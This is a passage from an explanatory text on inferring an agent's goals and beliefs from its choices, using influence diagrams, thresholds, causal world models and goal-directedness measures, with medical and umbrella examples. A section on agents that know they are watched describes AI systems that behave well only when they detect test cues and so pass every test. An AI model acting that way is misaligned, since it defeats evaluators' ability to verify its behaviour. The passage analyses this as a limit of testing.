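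In their model, someone sees some evidence and makes a yes-or-no decision that later proves right or wrong. For example, an emergency room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Each of the four combinations of decision and truth has a loss, but the losses affect the choice only through one number, c. The model scales the losses so that treating a healthy patient has a loss of c and failing to treat a heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. The doctor should treat a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. In the umbrella problem c is 1/w, so a w of 5 means taking the umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.2.

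The observer computes the probability of a heart attack for each patient and looks for the point at which the doctor starts to treat. Suppose that a patient's probability falls within ε below c with probability at least p_c · ε, and within ε above it with at least the same probability. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is then within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

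decisions. If every probability of a heart attack were equally common among patients, p_c would be 1, and 74 decisions would be enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients fell near the threshold, it would take 738. No algorithm can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

The umbrella problem with three forecasts fails the condition because none of its three chances of rain is close to 0.2. If the evidence always shows with certainty whether it will rain, every probability is 0 or 1. Any c between 0 and 1 then fits the decisions, so no algorithm can learn c precisely.

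Laidlaw and Russell also allow for a doctor who ignores some of the evidence. If the observer knows the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, the observer can compute each patient's probability from those two measurements, and the number of decisions needed follows the same formula. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the theorem requires an extra condition on how the possible decision rules differ, and its bound on the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Halving the error may then take about four times as many decisions instead of twice.

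These results cover a doctor who uses too little evidence, but not one who misjudges what the evidence means. Suppose a doctor with a c of 0.3 overestimates the odds of a heart attack by a factor of two. The doctor starts treating patients when the true probability is only 0.18, so an observer who relies on the true probabilities will conclude that c is 0.18. One use that Laidlaw and Russell propose is to check whether a doctor applies the same threshold to patients with and without insurance. A difference between the estimated thresholds could show that the doctor cares less about one group, or only that the doctor is wrong about how common heart attacks are in that group.

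### Inferring beliefs from known utilities

An observer can also infer unknown beliefs from known utilities. Suppose the observer knows that w is 5, which means the person takes the umbrella when they believe the chance of rain is above 0.2. After a sunny forecast, the person leaves it at home. The observer wants to know exactly how likely the person thinks rain is.

A film crew has set up a rain machine in the person's street. The person knows the machine will soak the street with probability α, and that otherwise the street will get wet only if it rains naturally. If they believe the chance of natural rain is q, the total chance of a soaking is α + (1 − α) · q. The observer raises α a little each sunny day and notes when the person starts taking the umbrella. If this happens at α = 1/9, then 1/9 + 8q/9 = 0.2, so q is 0.1.

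Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this trick into a general theorem about causal influence diagrams. It applies under the following conditions:

- The observer knows the agent's utility function.
- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the variables that its utility depends on.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities of those variables.
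- The agent performs well under every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips a variable without regard to the others, or hides something from the agent. The agent knows which intervention is in force.

If the agent always chooses optimally, its choices determine the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence its utility, including variables that the agent never sees. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams, except finely tuned cases such as those where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

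The result also holds approximately when the agent makes small mistakes. An agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible expected utility. If its regret is at most δ under every intervention, the observer can recover an approximate model, and for small δ the error grows in proportion to δ. The recovered graph may lack arrows for weak causal effects. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can use it to find policies with low regret.

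Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system with the same ability would need similar knowledge.

The theorem doesn't contradict the trade-off between beliefs and utilities, because it takes the utilities as known. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that behaviour cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model of the world without further assumptions. We also learn little from the theorem about agents with false beliefs, because it identifies an agent's beliefs by requiring the agent to do well, and an agent with a badly wrong model would do poorly under some intervention. The recovered model is the one implied by the agent's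 choices, and it need not correspond to anything stored inside the agent.

Two of the conditions limit its practical use. An observer would have to see the agent respond to an enormous range of interventions, and the extraction algorithm assumes exact knowledge of the agent's policy. Levine lists a version that works from a limited number of sampled choices as an open problem. The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment is less serious, because a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, which Levine describes, covers agents that pursue goals with many steps. If an agent can handle goals made of n sub-goals in sequence, an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

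### Predictions from a single environment

An observer usually sees an agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed environment. They ask what this implies about its decisions after someone intervenes in that environment.

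In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B to maximise the number of patients who recover. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. Types 1 and 4 have healthy blood pressure and the others don't. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows who recovers in the original environment, and who would recover with the second drug according to two models the system might have learned.

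| Patient type | Original: A | Original: B | Drug, model 1: A | Drug, model 1: B | Drug, model 2: A | Drug, model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy pressure) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 (healthy pressure) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share who recover | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

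Both models match the original environment perfectly. With the second drug, a system that has learned the first model will choose B, and one that has learned the second model will choose A. Even with unlimited data from the original environment, an observer cannot determine which model the system has.

The data do limit how far apart the treatments can be. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of all patients, already have healthy blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Half of them recover with A and all of them with B, which puts B ahead by 0.2 in the overall recovery rate. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy, so they could move the difference by up to 0.6 in either direction.

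B's advantage over A is therefore at least −0.4, and A's advantage over B is at least −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's minimum advantage is above 0. Both minimums are negative, so the system might choose either treatment.

The prediction would be possible if the new environment were more like the old one. Suppose a share h of patients already had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates. These patients would put B ahead by 0.5h, and the rest could change the difference by at most 1 − h. If h is above 2/3, B is better under every model that fits the data, so the observer can be sure the system will choose it.

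In this example the observer knows the system's goal, and the system is right about everything the observer has seen, so the ambiguity comes only from the system's beliefs about a situation that hasn't occurred. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful, since these beliefs also concern what would have happened under other conditions.

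### Agents that know someone is watching

All these methods assume that the agent would behave the same way if nobody were watching. Hansen and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that are learning about the observer, but an agent can respond to being watched without learning about the observer.

A child has a w of 2 and values a parent's approval at 0.5. After a cloudy forecast, leaving the umbrella at home lowers the child's utility by 0.70 on average, and taking it lowers it by 1. If the parent is at the window, approval reduces the loss from taking it to 0.5, so the child takes it. The parent concludes that w is at least 2.87. When the parent is away, the child leaves the umbrella at home.

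An observer could add a node to the diagram for whether someone is watching, and a utility node for approval. The diagram would then be correct, but every recorded choice would still come from mornings when the parent was at the window. The observer could infer from these records that the child dislikes getting wet or likes approval, but not how much each contributes.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this to tests of AI systems. Its theorem assumes that a tester observes a system in a finite set of situations, and that the system can respond to clues that it is being tested. It also assumes that two hypotheses about the system's values predict the same behaviour in every tested situation but different behaviour elsewhere. Under these assumptions, the tester cannot determine from the system's behaviour in the tests which hypothesis is true.

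The last assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It is plausible for any complicated agent and any finite test, even if the agent doesn't know it is being tested. If the agent does know, the problem is worse, because more tests of the same kind don't help. A system that behaves well only when it sees a certain clue will pass every test that contains the clue. Tests can still find faults, but passing one shows only how a system behaves in situations that look like the test.

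Santos-Grueiro also shows how to limit the difference using I, the information that a system's surroundings give about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, I lies between 0 and 0.69, which it reaches when the system can always tell them apart. The probability of any action can differ between tests and ordinary use by at most √(2I), which is 0.1 when I is 0.005. This limit is useful only if tests are very hard to distinguish from ordinary use. When I is 0.5, the limit is already 1, so it doesn't rule out a system that behaves perfectly in every test and never outside one.

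## Deciding which variables the utility depends on

So far, the observer has known which variables each utility node depends on and has had to learn only the entries in its table. An observer who must also choose these variables can leave out one that matters or include too many. For example, a child may take an umbrella to please a parent, but the observer may not have thought to include the parent's approval in the diagram. If no utility node depends on that approval, no choice of numbers can represent the child's motive.

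Leaving out a variable that the utility depends on often shows up in the data. Suppose the disutility of getting wet, w, is 8 when someone is wearing a suit and 2 when they are wearing old clothes. After a cloudy forecast, they take the umbrella only when they are wearing the suit. An observer who ignores clothes concludes that w is both above and below 2.87, so the region of possible values is empty. Including too many variables is harder to notice, because the fit to the data only improves.

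### A utility function for every policy

The umbrella problem with three forecasts has eight policies. When w was the only unknown, the diagram could explain four of them. If one utility node has arrows from Umbrella and Rain, and all four of its entries are free, the diagram can explain six. The advantage of taking the umbrella then changes steadily with the chance of rain, so the person may take it only above some chance of rain, or only below it. The diagram still can't explain taking it only after cloudy forecasts.

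If the utility node has arrows from Umbrella and Forecast instead, a utility function can explain any of the eight policies. For each forecast, the observer enters 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for the rest, as in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs. This function isn't constant, so the strict inequalities do not exclude it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the same kind of utility function to explain a creature twitching on the ground.

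With this node added to the original diagram, the observer can also no longer learn anything about w from the person's behaviour. A large enough bonus for following the policy outweighs any dislike of rain, so every value of w fits. The new node also can't predict how the person would respond to a new forecast, such as "stormy", because its table has no entries for it. An observer who knew w could predict that the person would take the umbrella whenever rain is likely enough.

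The utility function should be allowed to depend on actions, since carrying an umbrella, for example, is a nuisance in itself. The problem arises when the value of an action can vary freely with everything the agent knew when choosing it.

### Asking the decision maker

This problem did not arise in early work on learning influence diagrams from data. Heckerman (2013, originally 1995) argues in *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* that the decision maker knows the parents of the utility node with certainty, so an algorithm doesn't have to learn them. The same holds for the arrows into decision nodes, because decision makers know what information they have when they choose. The algorithm only has to learn the remaining variables' probabilities and the arrows between those variables, and it can treat past decisions as ordinary chance variables when doing so.

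This is reasonable for someone who builds a diagram to improve their own decisions. An outside observer has no access to that knowledge, and even decision makers may need help to put it into words. Bielza and colleagues describe how analysts elicit it in interviews. They start from an overall objective, divide it into more specific ones, and ask whether leaving each one out could change the best course of action. For a diagram about treating jaundice in newborns, doctors and parents together divided overall well-being into six attributes. The utility function in that problem has 5,400 entries, so a mistake about the attributes would have wasted a lot of work.

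Algorithms can also find such a hierarchy in data, but the one Bielza and colleagues describe needs examples already labelled with their utilities. Chajewska and Koller's search for additive structure likewise started from utilities that interviewers had elicited. Someone with only a record of choices needs another way to limit the possible parents of the utility node.

### A causal condition on value

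Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes to derive such limits from cause and effect. The value that x adds when y is already given is

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

In a causal graph, the children of a variable X are its direct effects, and its ancestors are its direct and indirect causes. Let N be any set of variables that contains neither X itself nor any of its children or ancestors. The condition is then

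u(X | children of X, N) = u(X | children of X).

In words, once the direct effects of X are fixed, only X's causes may change the value that X adds. The idea is that a variable matters because of its effects, and all its indirect effects pass through its direct ones.

In Vassend's main example, a doctor decides whether to give a patient an antibiotic, which can relieve the symptoms and can cause an adverse reaction. Both effects influence how long the patient stays in hospital and the patient's eventual health. Some patients have a risk factor that makes the reaction more likely. The condition implies that once we know whether the patient had relief and whether they had a reaction, the risk factor makes no difference to the value of having given the antibiotic. The risk factor still matters to the doctor's decision because it changes the probability of a reaction.

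Vassend's condition, value sufficiency, requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables. If the graph left out the adverse reaction, the risk factor would seem to affect the value of the antibiotic for no visible reason. The doctor should stop taking the risk factor into account if researchers discover that it does not cause reactions.

Vassend proves that the condition is equivalent to a rule for splitting up the utility function. The total utility is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its children. In the example this gives

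u(antibiotic, relief, reaction, stay, welfare) = u(welfare) + u(stay | welfare) + u(relief | stay, welfare) + u(reaction | stay, welfare) + u(antibiotic | relief, reaction).

With Vassend's illustrative numbers, high welfare has a utility of 100, a long stay −10, relief 10 and a reaction −30. The antibiotic adds 5 if it brings relief without a reaction. The total is therefore 115 for a patient who takes it, gets relief, has no reaction, leaves early and has high welfare. If the hospital starts preventing reactions with another drug, the doctor has to reassess only the antibiotic's own term, and the other terms in use stay the same.

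An analyst can draw an influence diagram from this sum. Each variable whose term isn't always zero gets a utility node, with arrows from the variable and its children. For example, the utility node for symptom relief has arrows from relief, length of stay and welfare. Bielza and colleagues review older graphs that also split utility into small tables, but the arrows in those graphs show what a person's preferences depend on. Vassend's arrows come from knowledge about the world, which an observer may have without knowing the person.

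For example, with 20 yes-or-no variables that have at most two children each, the terms need at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers, while a single table would need more than a million.

### Does the condition help an observer?

Vassend's procedure takes as input a list of the variables that have some value of their own. It determines which other variables belong in each table, but the list already contains much of what an observer wants to find out.

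The condition also does not always exclude the utility function that explains every policy. In the umbrella problem, rain causes the forecast, the forecast influences whether the person takes the umbrella, and rain and the umbrella together determine whether they get wet. If the forecast is on the list, its utility node has arrows from Forecast and from Forecast's child, Umbrella, which makes it the same node that explained all eight policies. The condition allows this node because the forecast is a cause of the choice, and Vassend lets a variable's causes affect its value so that people can care about how something came about.

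The observer can avoid this by treating the choice as an outside intervention and deleting the arrow from Forecast to Umbrella, as Vassend does when evaluating the antibiotic. The forecast's utility node then depends on the forecast alone, which the person can't influence. If the only other variables on the list are Umbrella and getting wet, the diagram explains six policies, and taking the umbrella only after cloudy forecasts again can't be justified.

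A more basic difficulty is that the people an observer watches may violate the condition, which Vassend proposes as a norm for rational decision makers. A doctor may feel much worse about a reaction in a patient with a known risk factor, even though the patient suffers no more than anyone else would. The risk factor then changes the value of having given the antibiotic, even with its effects held fixed. Adding blame to the graph as a shared effect would arguably restore the condition. But a missing shared effect could explain almost any violation, so an observer could rarely tell an irrational doctor from an incomplete graph.

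Vassend suggests using the condition to narrow down the reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, but does not develop an algorithm for this. The condition would not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. In a Markov decision process, the children of a state are the action and the next state, so the condition allows the state's term to depend on the state, the action and the next state. Shaping adds a quantity that depends only on a state and the next state, so the condition permits it.

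### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer can propose the utility's parents and check how well they account for the behaviour, instead of deriving them from a principle. MacDermott and colleagues provide a way to do this with a parametric-utility diagram, a set of causal influence diagrams that differ only in their utility tables. The observer picks target variables, and the set contains a diagram for every utility function of those variables.

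Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the agent's choices. One assumes that the agent pursues a utility function U with some degree of reliability, and the other is a random guess. For single decisions and Markov decision processes, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | context) − log(1/n_D) ) ],

where π is the agent's actual policy, π_β is the Boltzmann policy for U with rationality parameter β, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. If the observer doesn't know U, the score is the highest one that any utility function in the set achieves.

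In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The Boltzmann rule gives this probability when β = log 2, or 0.69. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, while a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

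We can read the score as an amount of evidence. After ten choices, the 80% mouse's record is typically about seven times as probable under the best goal hypothesis as under random movement. The factor is 1,024 for the perfectly reliable mouse. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit.

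MEG is adapted from maximum causal entropy but, unlike it, can evaluate any utility function the observer proposes and considers every level of competence. Considering every level also keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. With β fixed at 1, doubling the mouse's utilities would raise the reliable mouse's score from 0.57 to 0.67 and lower the 80% mouse's score from 0.17 to below zero, although the preferences are the same. MEG chooses the best β for each utility function, so halving β cancels the doubling and the score stays the same.

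### How the score depends on the variables

The table below shows the measure for two people in the umbrella problem. One takes the umbrella after a cloudy or rainy forecast, and the other takes it only after a cloudy one.

| Utility may depend on | Takes it after cloudy and rainy forecasts | Takes it only after cloudy forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella and Forecast | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Umbrella and Rain | 0.69 | 0.18 |
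| Getting wet | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Both people get the maximum score when the targets are Umbrella and Forecast, so the score is uninformative about both. With Umbrella and Rain as targets, the score distinguishes the sensible policy from the odd one. If the observer counts only getting wet, and not the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, even the sensible person scores poorly.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score on its own actions if the set of utility functions is rich enough. They avoid this by choosing targets that exclude the actions, such as the states of a Markov decision process, but this can hide a real preference, as the last row shows. They therefore treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong variables.

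Trying many sets of targets and keeping the one with the highest score is unreliable because it favours the means to an agent's goal over the goal itself. One of their theorems shows that if the agent's decisions affect a variable only through certain intermediate variables, the agent scores at least as high on the intermediate variables as on the final one. For example, if a mouse can influence whether it gets the cheese only through where it ends up, its position will score at least as high as getting the cheese.

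Another option is to allow every utility function but give the complicated ones less weight. *Agents and Devices* (2018) does this by averaging over all possible goals. In a large maze, "reach the cheese" has a much shorter description than a list of the right turn at every junction, so the list gets little weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to simplicity has less force here because the model of how the agent pursues its goal is fixed in advance, though the observer then has to trust that model.

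People who use inverse reinforcement learning face the same choice when they select reward features. The features determine what the reward can depend on and, if the reward is a weighted sum of them, how the variables combine. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state is also a decision about parents. In the earlier example of the cat that presses the left lever 71% of the time, a utility function of the lever and a utility function of the food both score 0.09 per choice, so the observer's choice of features would determine which of the two the cat seems to want.

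### Results in a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes blows the agent towards the cliff. They calculated the measure for the true reward function and for the best function of the agent's position that a small neural network could find.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made a random move some of the time. Both scores fell as random moves became more frequent. With 10% random moves, the true reward scored 2.4 and the network's function 26.1, and with 50% they scored 0.20 and 2.9. The function that predicted behaviour best was not the one the agent was built to pursue, and the size of the gap is a warning for anyone who wants to learn utilities this way. A likely reason is that the Boltzmann rule predicts few mistakes next to a cliff, whereas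 this agent made them everywhere. The network could fit this behaviour with a utility function under which those mistakes did little harm.

In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, and the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The network's score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true utility function did. An observer would conclude that the agent didn't care about the other goal squares, even though it valued them just as much.

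The method also requires running trial policies in the environment or in a good model of it. The network's search may not find the best function, so the resulting score is only a lower bound.

### Later work on goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like this one confuse wanting a goal with being able to reach it. Their own measure is

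(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, given noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. To estimate each model's full ability, they separately tested how accurately it could measure a block, then simulated how well it could do on the tower task with that accuracy. Most of the models, which date from spring 2025 or earlier, fell short of their ability, often because they took too few measurements. This method separates motivation from skill, but the tester has to know the goal already, so it cannot help find the parents of an unknown utility function.

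Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measures can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it would still want the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow. Each question adds a possible parent to the utility node, and no list of them is ever complete. They also note that a single-agent diagram doesn't fit two mice competing for the same cheese, because each mouse's best move depends on the other's. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded much of this. The score still isn't arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the variables will calculate the same number, and they can test their choice of variables by predicting what the mouse does when someone replaces the cheese.

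An experiment with a language model in a maze shows how hard this choice can be. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. An observer could add the key to the parents of the utility node, or leave it out and count the detours as errors, perhaps caused by a habit of treating keys as useful.

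Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot settle what such a system pursues, and they also examined the model's internal activity. They could use this activity to recover a rough map of the maze, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. But the map shows how the model represents its surroundings, so it is better evidence about the model's beliefs than about whether it values the key.
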